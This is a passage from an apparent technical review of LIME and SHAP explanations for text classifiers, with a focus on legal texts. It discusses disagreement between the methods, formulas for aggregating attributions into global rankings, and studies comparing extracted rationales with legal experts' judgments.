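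### Agreement between methods

LIME and SHAP can disagree even without sampling noise, because they divide the credit for a combination of words differently. Suppose a classifier adds 0.10 to a clause's score if it contains "without", and another 0.36 if it contains all three of "may", "not" and "sublet". The exact Shapley values are 0.10 for "without" and 0.12 for each of the other three words. Equal-weight LIME also gives "without" 0.10, but gives the others only 0.09 each. SHAP therefore ranks "without" as the least important of the four words, and LIME ranks it as the most important, although both calculations are correct.

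Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often this kind of conflict arises. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had come across conflicting explanations of the same prediction. All but one thought that the numbers from different methods could not be compared directly, so most looked at the top features, their order and their signs.

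Krishna and colleagues explained an LSTM's classification of news articles with LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. They compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, a quarter of the average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, which is poor, although two random rankings of 44 words would score only about 0.02. Random sampling is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement, because the researchers used either enough samples for the explanations to stabilize or many more than earlier work recommended.

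LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were between 0.4 and 0.6, while KernelSHAP's were between 0.2 and 0.4. This does not mean LIME is more faithful, because four of the six methods use gradients, and a method that resembles those four will agree with more of the group. A different selection of methods could have favoured KernelSHAP.

Agreement may be higher on the single most important word. *PLEX* (2025), which proposes a method for explaining text classifiers without masking, compared its method with LIME on emotion detection. The two methods chose the same top word in nearly 80% of sentences, but the overlap fell to 55% for the top two words and about 50% for the top three.

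LIME and SHAP may also agree more when they score units larger than single words. When Krishna and colleagues applied LIME and KernelSHAP to regions of images, the rank correlation between them was 0.90. Legal researchers could test whether the two methods agree as closely on judgments when they mask paragraphs instead of words.

Another proposal is to train the classifier so that different explanation methods agree about it (*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, 2023). This may give users a clearer picture, but agreement produced by training is not independent evidence that the explanations are right.

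People have little to guide them when explanations disagree. In 86% of responses to a separate survey by Krishna and colleagues, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or had no idea how to decide. They chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when they saw it disagree with another method. A legal team that uses both SHAP and LIME should decide how to handle conflicts before seeing the results.

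### Agreement between classifiers

Retraining a model on the same data can also change the explanation. For *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) trained 200 text classifiers per dataset with different random seeds. They kept those with equivalent accuracy and used only texts on which all the kept classifiers made the same prediction. Their explanation method, layer-wise relevance propagation, traces the output back through the network and has no randomness, so any differences between explanations came from the classifiers.

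When the task was to tell sentences containing "John" from sentences containing "James", the explanations agreed almost perfectly. When random words replaced "James", only the absence of "John" identified the other class. For that class, the average correlation between one classifier's explanation and the mean of the others fell to about 0.7. Attributions can only go to words in the text, so there was no obvious word to highlight. Lease classifiers face the same difficulty with categories such as the absence of an obligation.

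Explanations were also less stable when classifiers separated news from opinion in press articles than when they sorted scientific abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics. Loncour and colleagues suggest this is because the scientific fields have more distinctive vocabularies. The press articles were also more than twice as long as the abstracts, which may have contributed. Many legal categories are probably more like news and opinion, since texts in different categories use the same terms.

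In *Contrast Is All You Need*, Kilic, Bex and Gatt (2023) compared LIME explanations for two versions of LEGAL-BERT that classify contract provisions. They trained one in the usual way on 9,756 examples, and the other on only 800 with SetFit, a method that teaches the model which pairs of texts belong together. Their micro-F1 scores were similar, at 0.673 and 0.681, but LIME weighted words differently for each model. Kilic and colleagues concluded that the SetFit model relied more confidently on legally informative words, such as "dividend" for provisions on adjustments and "binding" for provisions on authority.

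SetFit's F1 score was higher than the other model's for adjustments (0.857 against 0.737) but much lower for authority (0.290 against 0.506), so more weight on sensible words did not mean better classification. Kilic and colleagues did not repeat the LIME runs, so some of the differences between the explanations may be noise. They give the size of LIME's neighbourhood as 25, which is probably the default kernel width. If 25 was instead the number of masked copies, most of those differences could be noise.

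Differences between models matter even more when auditors have no access to the system they are auditing. Rawal and colleagues repeated an audit by the news organisation The Markup of Amazon's product rankings. They could not query Amazon's system, so they trained five stand-in models (two random forests and three logistic regressions) on product listings collected from the site. The models predicted the rankings with accuracies between 0.69 and 0.72.

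The SHAP and LIME explanations varied considerably from one stand-in to another. With The Markup's model, the most important feature was whether the product was an Amazon brand, followed by its reviews. A random forest with standard settings had the same accuracy of 0.69 but gave different importances. Either side in a dispute could therefore choose the stand-in that supported its case.

Rawal and colleagues attribute the differences to models that make similar predictions in different ways. But equally accurate models don't necessarily make similar predictions. Two models that are each wrong 31% of the time could disagree on as many as 62% of the cases, so some of the explanations may have differed because the models' predictions did. In either case, the explanations describe the stand-in models, and an accuracy of about 0.70 is weak evidence that any of these models works like Amazon's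 system. Even direct access to a system is not a complete safeguard, because someone can build a model that misleads both SHAP and LIME about which features it uses.

### Why a stable explanation can still be unfaithful

A method that always highlighted the first word of a text would pass every test of repeated runs and agree perfectly across classifiers, yet it would reveal nothing about any of them. Repeating a calculation only exposes the part of its error that varies:

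average squared error = bias² + variance

The exact Shapley value of "not" in the lease clause is 0.45. A method that returned 0.20 every time would have no variance but would always be off by 0.25. One that returned 0.40 half the time and 0.50 the other half would look less reliable, but it would always be within 0.05 of the exact value. Averaging several runs would bring the second method close to 0.45 but would not change the first method's result.

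Hwang and colleagues found that replacing SHAP's background records with a small number of cluster averages made repeated explanations more similar, but the results could differ sharply from those based on the full background data. A user who looked only at stability would have preferred the cluster averages.

High agreement between explanations can also make a good test score less informative. When Spieker and colleagues tested whether differences between explanations reflect differences between models, LIME got a perfect score on the wine data. But it almost always ranked the same feature first for every model, so there were hardly any differences to check.

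Even an exact calculation, which has no bias or variance, may not give users the information they need. For example, exact SHAP can give the word "may" a value of zero on every run even though deleting it would change the classifier's score.

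## Combining many local explanations into a global one

A lawyer auditing a lease classifier may want to know which words it generally treats as signs of a prohibition. An explanation of one clause cannot show this. Aggregation is meant to show it by combining the attributions from many clauses into a single ranking of words. The ranking does not replace the individual explanations. In an example from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025), interest rates are the most important factor in mortgage defaults overall, but for one client the key factor is an unusually high debt-to-income ratio.

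### From single texts to a ranking

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run LIME or SHAP on every text in a collection.
2. Group the attributions by word, and usually also by the category the classifier chose.
3. Combine each group into one number.
4. Rank the words by that number.
5. Remove the top-ranked words from the texts and see how far the classifier's scores fall.

Even grouping words involves choices. Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *From large language models to small logic programs*, reduced words to their dictionary forms so that a concept's score would not be split among several spellings. In a lease, this would merge "term" and "terms", although "term" often means the length of the lease and "terms" its conditions.

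### Four formulas and their assumptions

Let W(i, j) be the attribution of word j in text i. Ribeiro and colleagues, in the paper that introduced LIME, score each word by

LIME importance(j) = √( Σ |W(i, j)| )

where the sum runs over all texts. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, proposed two alternatives. One divides the sum by n(j), the number of texts in which the word has a non-zero attribution:

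average importance(j) = Σ |W(i, j)| / n(j)

The other lowers the score of words whose attributions are spread over several categories:

homogeneity-weighted importance(j) = [1 − (H(j) − Hmin) / (Hmax − Hmin)] · LIME importance(j)

H(j) is the entropy of word j's importance across categories, −Σ p(c, j) · log p(c, j), where p(c, j) is the word's LIME importance for category c divided by its total across all categories. Entropy is zero if all the importance falls in one category and highest if it is spread evenly. Hmin and Hmax are the lowest and highest entropies of any word.

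SHAP users commonly take the mean absolute value over all N texts, as *φ-Table* (2025) describes:

mean absolute SHAP(j) = (1/N) · Σ |φ(i, j)|

Suppose a collection has 100 texts, 50 in each of two categories. The word "the" has an attribution of 0.01 in all 100 texts. "Prohibited" has an attribution of 0.30 in three texts, all in the same category.

| | "the" | "prohibited" |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute attributions | 1.00 | 0.90 |
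| LIME importance | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Mean absolute value over all 100 texts | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Average importance | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Homogeneity-weighted importance | 0 | 0.95 |

LIME importance ranks "the" first because it is based on the assumption that words that occur more often have more effect on the classifier. The mean absolute value is based on the same assumption. Taking a square root or dividing every sum by the same N doesn't change the order of the words, so the two formulas always produce the same ranking from the same attributions. If a program averages only over the texts that contain the word, the result is the average importance instead. Anyone reporting a mean absolute SHAP value should therefore state which texts were included in the mean.

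Average importance can mislead when a word's effect depends on where it occurs. If "not" has an attribution of 0.45 in ten prohibitions and 0.01 in 90 other clauses, its average is 0.054, lower than that of a word that occurs once with an attribution of 0.06. A separate average for each category would solve this particular problem.

Homogeneity weighting assumes that an important word points to one category, which is risky for legal text. Suppose a classifier has only two categories, prohibitions and clauses that relieve the tenant of an obligation. If "not" matters equally for both, the method would give it a score of zero, the same as "the". The method also works less well when the categories differ in size. If 90 of the 100 texts were in one category, "the" would score about 0.19 instead of zero, because most of its importance would come from the larger category.

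All four formulas use absolute values, so they don't show whether a word raised or lowered the score. *φ-Table* also points out that the usual SHAP ranking leaves out uncertainty and stability. A signed average beside each word would show the direction of its average effect. A count of texts would let a lawyer see that the 0.30 for "prohibited" is based on three texts.

### Testing the ranking on the classifier

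Van der Linden and colleagues compared LIME importance with their two alternatives on two text classifiers. They trained an LSTM to label 3,000 sentences from online reviews as positive or negative, and a convolutional network (a design that looks for short patterns of words) to sort about 20,000 newsgroup posts into 20 topics. The LSTM's accuracy was 0.85 and the convolutional network's was about 0.75. They ran LIME on the test texts, used each formula to combine the results into a global ranking of words, and removed words from every text in that order. They then calculated each ranking's average AOPC over all the test texts.

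LIME importance did only slightly better than removing words at random. Its curve started no more steeply than the random one, so even its top-ranked words mattered no more than average. Both alternatives did clearly better. The average importance was slightly ahead on the review sentences, and homogeneity weighting led by more on the newsgroups. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that homogeneity weighting did better there because a word can be decisive for one of 20 topics and irrelevant to the rest, which lowers its average importance.

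The average importance may have succeeded partly because the researchers calculated the rankings and tested them on the same texts. If a word occurs in only one text, its average is its attribution in that text, so removing it tests the local explanation again. Most words in any collection are rare, so a ranking by average could follow the local rankings closely without describing the classifier's general behaviour.

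Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) later found the opposite about averages in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*. They used Anchors, which marks each word as an anchor or not instead of giving it a weight. A word is an anchor if the classifier's prediction usually stays the same when that word is kept and other words change. They classified tweets by sentiment and Amazon reviews as spam or not, using texts of at most 200 characters. For each category, they removed only the 20 top-ranked words, so texts containing none of them stayed the same.

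On this test, the average did worst. For one category of toy reviews, its top words included "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths", which are too rare to affect many texts. The square-root formula did well, although its list for the same category included "it", "the" and "to". Homogeneity weighting made little difference, because most words were anchors for at most one category.

Mor and colleagues proposed a formula that, at the setting they used, doubles a word's share of all anchors and subtracts its share of all non-anchors. If "the" accounts for 2% of anchors and 5% of non-anchors, it scores −0.01. A word that accounts for 1% of anchors and 0.1% of non-anchors scores 0.019. The formula performed about as well as the square-root formula, but its lists contained fewer common words.

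The two studies' conclusions about averages are compatible because their tests measured different things. Van der Linden and colleagues removed some words from every text, so a rare word could count heavily in the one text where it occurred. Mor and colleagues tested a short list of words for a whole category, which is closer to what a lawyer would receive. For such a list, a plain average needs at least a minimum number of occurrences for each word.

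Mor and colleagues used a minimum of five in their faster version and excluded common function words, although "not" was the top word for one category of toy reviews in their unfiltered results.

Mor and colleagues also tested whether the listed words could change predictions. They wrote short sentences containing a top-ranked word and added them to every text with the opposite label. Adding "It is just a small item" lowered accuracy by 60%, while replacing "small" with "usual" in that sentence lowered it by only 8%. They chose the sentences by hand, so the effect sizes may not be typical. But the test is easy to repeat on a legal classifier, and unlike deleting words, it leaves the original text intact.

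The time needed for aggregation grows with the number of texts explained. The published Anchors code took almost two days on 10,000 documents, and Mor and colleagues reduced this to minutes. In *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024) measured about 1.1 seconds per explanation for LIME and 40 seconds for SHAP on a classifier with 1,000 word features. At those speeds, 10,000 explanations would take about three hours with LIME and more than four and a half days with SHAP.

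### Why SHAP values are easier to add up

Adding attributions from different texts only makes sense if they measure the same thing. SHAP values have a common unit because, as *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes, the values for each text add up exactly to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Suppose 100 lease clauses score a combined 40 above their baselines. The signed SHAP values of all their words also add up to 40. If the values for "not" add up to 18, they make up 45% of the total.

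LIME coefficients don't allow this calculation because they don't add up to that difference. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that this also makes it hard to check whether an explanation is complete. Van der Linden and colleagues add that the size of the coefficients depends on the number of words in the explanation and on the score being explained. One text can therefore count for more than another for reasons unrelated to the importance of its words.

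Dividing the coefficients in each LIME explanation by the sum of their absolute values would give every text the same total weight. But a clause the classifier only narrowly labelled as a prohibition would then count as much as one it labelled with high confidence.

SHAP's advantage is that its values can be added across texts, but this depends on using the same scale and masking for every text, with similar baselines. It also applies only to signed values. Two words with values of 0.50 and −0.40 together raise the score by 0.10, but their absolute values add up to 0.90. The usual ranking by mean absolute SHAP value therefore loses this advantage.

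### What averaging removes

Averaging reduces errors that vary randomly from text to text. If each attribution has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.10, the average over 100 texts has an error of about 0.01, and over 400 texts about 0.005. Mor and colleagues found evidence of this benefit when they let Anchors use fewer samples per word. Single results became less certain, but the combined lists generally improved and took less time to produce.

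Averaging explanations over more texts does not reduce an error that they all share. With its default sampling, LIME would give "sublet" about −0.05 in the lease clause, although the word never lowers the classifier's score. Averaging over a thousand clauses of the same form would estimate that wrong value very precisely. The same applies if a classifier reacts oddly to mask tokens or never processes the middle of long judgments.

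Taking absolute values before averaging can turn random error into systematic error. Suppose that "the" has no effect on the classifier but, because of sampling noise, gets a score of 0.01 in half the texts and −0.01 in the other half. Its signed average is zero, but its mean absolute value is 0.01, and adding more texts will not reduce it. This is another reason common words rise in rankings based on summed absolute values.

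Combining explanations also doesn't make different methods agree. Agiollo and colleagues applied seven explanation methods to BERT classifiers on nine datasets and compared the combined scores. When they averaged each word's scores, most pairs of methods, including LIME and SHAP, had little or no correlation, even on the simple task of detecting spam text messages. When they summed the scores, the correlations were strong, but they attribute this to word frequency. A word with almost no effect that appears 5,000 times can outrank an influential word that appears ten times, and this happens with every method.

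The paper's formula for the average divides every word's sum by the same N, which could not change a correlation. Since the correlations did change, the software presumably divided by each word's own number of occurrences. If so, some of the disagreement may still be random noise, because most words occur too rarely for averaging to help much. Comparing LIME and SHAP only on words with, say, at least 50 occurrences would show more clearly how much of the disagreement is noise.

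### Sample cases and rules instead of a word list

A global explanation can also be a small set of well-chosen examples. Ribeiro and colleagues' method, submodular pick, looks for the set of texts with the highest total LIME importance, counted over every word that appears in at least one of the texts' explanations. Finding the best set is computationally hard, so the method adds one text at a time, choosing the one that increases the total most.

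For example, suppose "not" has an importance of 0.9, "may" 0.8, "shall" 0.7 and "sublet" 0.5. One clause's explanation contains "may" and "not", another's contains "not" and "sublet", and a third's contains only "shall". The method first picks the clause with "may" and "not", which adds 1.7. It then picks the "shall" clause, which adds 0.7, because "not" is already covered and the remaining clause would add only 0.5 for "sublet". A word such as "the" does less harm here than in a ranking, because if it appears in every explanation, it adds the same amount to every candidate in the first pick and nothing afterwards.

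Ribeiro and colleagues found that people made better choices about models and features after seeing these examples than after seeing random ones. Van der Linden and colleagues object that this result does not show whether the examples represent the classifier's overall behaviour.

*EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) selects surrogate models instead of texts. It starts with several hundred local surrogates, measures how well each one predicts the classifier's output on every item, and chooses a few that together give the smallest error. On many of the datasets tested, five surrogates matched the accuracy of 500. The results were at least as good as those of submodular pick, and both methods took seconds once the local explanations existed.

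This would suit a lease classifier that recognises some prohibitions by "may not" and others by "is forbidden to", since each pattern could have its own surrogate. But all twelve datasets were tables of numbers. A LIME surrogate for one clause has coefficients only for the words in that clause, so it may be of no use for a clause with different wording. The user also has to know which of the five surrogates applies to a new case. Seppäläinen and colleagues used the surrogate assigned to the most similar training item. On one dataset, even the full set of local surrogates predicted new cases less accurately than a single linear model.

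Agiollo and colleagues instead turn the top-ranked words into rules. They record which of these words each text contains and which pairs occur close together in a given order. They then train a decision tree on this information to imitate BERT's predictions, and rewrite the tree as a list of if-then rules. Unlike a ranking, a rule can require that "may" be followed by "not". The table gives the share of predictions on which the rules agreed with BERT, using the top 250 words per category.

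| Texts | Words chosen by LIME | Words chosen by SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 86.8% | 86.4% |
| Spam comments on YouTube | 92.8% | 80.4% |
| Tweets about protests in Baltimore | 95.1% | 94.1% |
| Tweets about the 2016 US election | 76.7% | 70.5% |
| Tweets about Hurricane Sandy | 60.1% | 57.2% |

LIME leads in every row, which shows that its words were more useful for building a tree, but not that its attributions were more accurate. The result for text messages is also weaker than it looks, because about 87% of the messages in that dataset are legitimate, and a single rule calling every message legitimate would agree with BERT about as often. More accurate rule sets are also harder to read. For YouTube comments, the LIME rule set had 68 rules with an average of 13 conditions each. With only 50 words per category, it had 32 shorter rules, but agreement fell to 88%.

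### German tenancy law: comparing the ranking with an expert's rules

In *Semantic types of legal norms in German laws*, Waltl, Bonczek and colleagues (2018) compared combined LIME explanations with rules based on a legal expert's knowledge. A single expert assigned each of the 601 sentences of tenancy law in the German Civil Code to one of nine types, such as duty, permission or prohibition. The researchers then built two classifiers. One used handwritten rules, which they revised over four rounds until the F1 score reached 0.78. The other was a linear support vector machine, which adds up a weight for each word, and it scored 0.83.

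They first looked at single sentences. One required a lessor to compensate a lessee for certain costs, with the construction "hat ... zu ersetzen" (has to compensate). The classifier labelled it a duty with a confidence of 0.80. LIME gave "hat" a weight of 0.23, "zu" 0.17 and "ersetzen" 0.08, and the expert confirmed that a person would use the same words to classify the sentence.

Waltl and colleagues built the global explanation by adding up the signed LIME weights of each word for each type, using only correctly classified sentences. The top five words for duties were "muss" (must), "sind" (are), "hat" (has), "zu" (to) and "ist" (is). These largely match the expert's rules, which look for "hat", "ist" or "sind" followed by "zu" and an infinitive. The top words for permissions were also ones the expert would expect: "kann" and "können" (can), "darf" (may), "berechtigt" (entitled) and "vereinbaren"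 (agree).

The expert's rules treat "nicht" (not) as a sign of a prohibition, but in the combined explanation it was among the five words that counted most strongly against one. The five words that counted most strongly for a prohibition were "kann", "berechtigt", "der" (the), "in" and "Mieter" (tenant). "Kann" and "berechtigt" were also top words for permissions, so a lawyer can learn little from the list about how the classifier tells the two types apart.

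Waltl and colleagues report the contradiction without explaining it. The statute contains only 18 prohibitions, so the classifier had few examples to learn from, and "nicht" is also common in other types of sentence. The classifier may have learned a poor rule, or the LIME weights may be misleading. The researchers could have settled this by comparing the LIME sums with the linear model's own weights, which can be read directly. That would also have been a good test of the aggregation method. This comparison would not be possible with BERT, which has no single weight for each word.

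The list for indemnities, meaning sentences that release someone from a duty, has a similar problem. There were only eight such sentences, and two of the top five words, "herbeigeführt" (brought about) and "Verschlechterung" (deterioration), come from a provision on ordinary wear and tear. They describe that provision's subject and would not help identify indemnities elsewhere. Waltl and colleagues rightly suggest using such lists to detect overfitting.

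The sums include only correctly classified sentences, which was meant to avoid bias but also hides the classifier's mistakes. If "kann" led the classifier to label some prohibitions as permissions, those sentences would be missing from the sums. An auditor should make a second list from the misclassified sentences.

Waltl and colleagues also found that removing common words from legal text before training lowered the F1 score from 0.83 to 0.75. They suggest that common words help by counting against the wrong types. A simpler explanation is that the German list of common words they used includes "muss", "kann", "hat" and "nicht", which express duties, permissions and prohibitions.

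The lists for duties and permissions support Waltl and colleagues' conclusion that the classifier partly learned what the expert knew, though they acknowledge that they did not compare the two systematically. Agreement with an expert is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but Waltl and colleagues did not remove the top words to see whether the predictions changed.

### Whether readers prefer global explanations

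Cesarini and colleagues asked 42 people recruited online to classify film reviews with and without explanations. The participants also rated four kinds of explanation from 1 to 5 and chose the one they trusted most:

| Explanation | Scope | Average satisfaction | Chosen as most trustworthy (of 39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | global | 3.04 | 27 |
| Decision tree | global | 2.96 | 9 |
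| Anchors | groups of similar texts | 2.62 | 1 |
| LIME | local | 2.55 | 2 |

Participants preferred the global explanations but found them less practical. The researchers judged usefulness by how quickly participants classified a review, and Anchors helped most. This measure is incomplete because a quick answer can be wrong.

The logistic regression and decision tree were simple models trained to imitate the whole classifier, so these global explanations did not come from combining local ones. The logistic regression matched about 99% of the classifier's predictions, which is unsurprising because the classifier was also linear. A simple model trained to imitate BERT would probably match its predictions much less often.

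Participants' reasons for their choices suggest that they were judging plausibility. They trusted explanations whose words seemed relevant to films, and Cesarini and colleagues think global explanations did better because they tend to contain such words. LIME's words could be less familiar even when they mattered more for the review being explained.

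## How legal experts judge the explanations

Cesarini and colleagues' participants judged explanations of film reviews, and lawyers may judge explanations of legal texts differently. A few studies have compared the passages that LIME, SHAP and similar methods select with those that people trained in law consider important. These comparisons measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, but a mismatch still needs explaining, because either the explanation or the classifier could be at fault.

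### SHAP and LIME on Indian appeals

Rawal and colleagues had to use stand-in models for their Amazon audit, but they also studied a legal classifier that they could query directly. It is a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, fine-tuned to predict whether an Indian court accepted or rejected an appeal. Law students had marked the passages they thought were responsible for each judgment, and Rawal and colleagues tested how well each explanation method ranked these passages above the others.

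Rawal and colleagues' main measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen marked passage gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one. For example, two marked and three unmarked passages make six pairs. If the marked passage scores higher in five of them, the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores should give about 0.5. Rawal and colleagues gave longer passages more weight and reversed the signs of the attributions for rejected appeals, so that a high score always meant a passage supported the prediction.

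| Method | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of Thumb (Rawal and colleagues' own method) | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| SHAP | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| LIME | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Random scores | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The precision-recall measure puts more emphasis than AUROC on keeping unmarked passages out of the top ranks. Rawal and colleagues prefer AUROC because precision-recall depends heavily on how much text the annotators marked. SHAP scores higher than LIME on both. Random scores had an average AUROC of 0.47 instead of the expected 0.50, which suggests that chance can move an average over these 101 cases by about 0.03. SHAP's lead of 0.12 over LIME is much larger than that, but Rule of Thumb's lead over SHAP is not much larger than 0.03.

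The default settings may account for much of the difference between SHAP and LIME. LIME used 5,000 masked copies of each text, ten times as many as SHAP, but it gave each distinct word a single coefficient, so "appellant" scored the same in a passage the students had marked as in one they had ignored. SHAP's partition explainer scores blocks of text by position. These blocks can be long, but this did little harm because the passages were at least 75 characters long. If Rawal and colleagues also kept LIME's default limit of ten words per explanation, many passages would have contained no scored word. LIME might do much better if it masked whole passages.

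The choice of cases also made agreement more likely. Rawal and colleagues removed every case that the classifier got wrong, which was reasonable because the students had explained the court's actual decision and their passages could not be expected to explain a mistaken prediction. The results therefore do not cover the cases in which a lawyer would most need an explanation. After this and other exclusions, 502 cases remained, and the researchers explained a random fifth of them.

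The texts also seem to include the court's own reasoning. The example in Rawal and colleagues' paper, a tax appeal from Madras, contains the words "In our opinion" and the conclusion that the amounts claimed were not deductible. A law student and a classifier can both identify the outcome from a sentence like that. Agreement would probably be lower if the classifier were given only the facts.

Rawal and colleagues caution that their scores measure alignment with the law students' judgment and do not necessarily identify better explanations. This applies equally to their own method, which works differently from LIME and SHAP. Rule of Thumb collects the classifier's predictions on many cases and trains one simple model to reproduce them:

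C(x) ≈ F( Σ f(xⱼ) + G )

Here C(x) is the classifier's prediction for text x, xⱼ is a numerical representation of token j, f(xⱼ) is the token's importance, G is a baseline, and F is the sigmoid function. Training hides tokens at random, so the simple model must learn to estimate the prediction from the remaining tokens.

A token therefore counts as important if its presence helps to predict the classifier's answer, even if removing it would change nothing. Shapley values based on the classifier's expected output have the same drawback. For the appeals, Rawal and colleagues took the token representations from the RoBERTa classifier, which a user of a commercial model could not do. To explain GPT-4.1-nano's classifications of film reviews, they used representations from another model and obtained an AUROC of 0.72.

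The main advantage of Rule of Thumb is speed. On a laptop without GPU acceleration, a SHAP explanation took 22 minutes on average, so 101 cases would take about 37 hours. The first Rule of Thumb explanation took about 19 minutes, including training, and each further one took less than a tenth of a millisecond. For a lawyer with a single disputed case, the two methods would take about the same time, and Rule of Thumb would also need the classifier's predictions on several hundred other cases.

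### What an expert made of extracted passages from Strasbourg

The law students marked the judgments without seeing any explanations. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026), a legal expert read the passages that explanation methods had selected.

Namazov and colleagues first had to correct the data. In a dataset of human rights cases from 2019, only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labelled "no violation" were labelled correctly. Most of the others were inadmissible, so the court had never decided whether there was a violation. They built a new collection and used 1,573 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. They fine-tuned LEGAL-BERT to tell the two groups apart, and it reached an F1 score of 0.77.

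They then applied two methods that select passages instead of scoring single words. Masked Rationale Creation (MaRC) searches for short, connected passages that are enough on their own to preserve the prediction and whose removal weakens it. Instance-Specific Rationale extraction (ISR) starts from seven ways of scoring tokens, including LIME, attention weights and random scores. For each case, it selects the passages that change the classifier's output most when masked.

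To test faithfulness, Namazov and colleagues compared each result with the classifier's score for a fully masked text. Leaving aside a rule that sets negative differences to zero, their measures are

normalised sufficiency = (score with only the passages − fully masked score) / (full score − fully masked score)

normalised comprehensiveness = (full score − score without the passages) / (full score − fully masked score)

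Higher values are better for both normalised sufficiency and normalised comprehensiveness. In the lease clause, keeping only "may" and "not" gives a normalised sufficiency of (0.60 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 0.625. Removing both words gives a normalised comprehensiveness of 1, because the score falls all the way to 0.10.

| Method | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | F1 with only the passages | F1 without the passages (lower is better) |
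|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

LIME did slightly better than random scores on sufficiency and almost the same on comprehensiveness. However, removing the passages LIME selected lowered F1 from 0.77 to 0.41, the largest fall for any method. F1 changes only when a case changes category, while the normalised measures include every change in the classifier's confidence. LIME therefore seems to have found text that mattered for some predictions, though a classifier that gave every case the same label would score about 0.33.

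MaRC's high scores are less surprising because it searches for passages with the properties that the normalised measures test. When Namazov and colleagues retrained the classifier after removing the top-ranked tokens, ISR did better than MaRC, and attention weights did better than both. They did not test SHAP. El Kacemi and colleagues' SHAP results for Strasbourg cases cannot replace that missing test, because they include neither a random ranking for comparison nor a correction for the score on fully masked text.

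The expert review covered ten cases in which the court had found a violation, five concerning Article 6 and five concerning Article 8, on private and family life. One expert read the facts and marked the passages that supported the outcome. For each case, a second expert then read three sets of passages, selected by MaRC, ISR and the first expert, without the surrounding text. The second expert judged whether each set supported a finding of violation and whether it was sufficient to conclude that one had occurred. This judgment of sufficiency is a legal one, unrelated to the sufficiency score in the table.

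ISR's passages failed on both questions in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's failed on both in seven. Many of the passages were fragments such as "stated that, based" or pieces of a date and a paragraph number. The expert wrote of the ISR passages from one Russian property case, "Random words, rationales do not make any sense at all." The first expert had chosen whole paragraphs or long continuous sections that kept the events in order. These selections came to 91 passages and 3,959 tokens across the ten cases, compared with 168 passages and 5,183 tokens for MaRC. Namazov and colleagues report that the first expert's passages were far more sufficient.

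Ten cases and one expert are not much evidence, but an earlier round with four experts had similar results. On five other cases, they decided by majority vote that only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the outcome on their own. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR.

These verdicts do not show that lawyers reject LIME. The expert never rated LIME's passages separately, and ISR could choose any of its seven scoring methods for a given case. ISR also cut its passages to a set number of tokens, regardless of where sentences began or ended, so some of the rejections may be due to the cutting rather than the choice of facts. Extending every passage to a full sentence would show how much this mattered, but it would also add words that the method had not selected. A better rating would therefore not prove that the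 method had explained the classifier better.

The expert review cost thousands of euros, so Namazov and colleagues tested whether language models could replace the second expert. Llama 3.1 had the best agreement on sufficiency, at 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71. The three models they tested date from 2023 or 2024, so current models might do better.

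### Other ratings by lawyers and students

In an earlier study, *Explainable artificial intelligence, lawyer's perspective*, Górski and Ramakrishna (2021) applied SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM to a legal text classifier. Grad-CAM uses a neural network's gradients to find the important parts of an input. Legal professionals judged how accurate the explanations were, rating SHAP and LIME separately. They also described the qualities they would want in a legal decision system, but Górski and Ramakrishna treated this part of the study as a pilot. The study is useful for later research mainly because of its design, since comparing SHAP and LIME requires separate ratings on the same classifier.

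Dozens of legal experts tested *LegalAnalytics*, the tool that matches Brazilian Supreme Court appeals to topics, and its developers report consistently positive feedback. The experts judged the whole system, including its interface and its comparison of each appeal with relevant precedents. Their feedback suggests that lawyers can like a tool with LIME highlights, but it does not show whether they would have liked this one less without the highlights, or with SHAP highlights instead.

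LIME got very low ratings in *Enhancing Legal Text Entailment*, a University of Ottawa master's thesis (Custeau, 2025). The thesis studied classifiers that decide whether a paragraph from an existing case supports the decision in a new one. For 28 examples, two raters compared LIME's top six keywords for a RoBERTa classifier with explanations written by language models. They found LIME's keywords adequate in 3.57% of cases (one of the 28) and GPT-4o's explanations adequate in 82.14%. LIME's trust score was 23.21%, close to the minimum of 20%, which would mean every explanation was rated one out of five.

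The raters were graduate students in information science and computer science, so their ratings are not evidence of what lawyers think. The ratings do support the modest conclusion that six words without context hardly read as an explanation. They are weaker evidence for preferring GPT-4o's explanations, because Custeau included the correct label in the prompts. A model can write a convincing justification for a label it is given, even if it would have predicted the opposite.

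### When the explanation and the expert disagree

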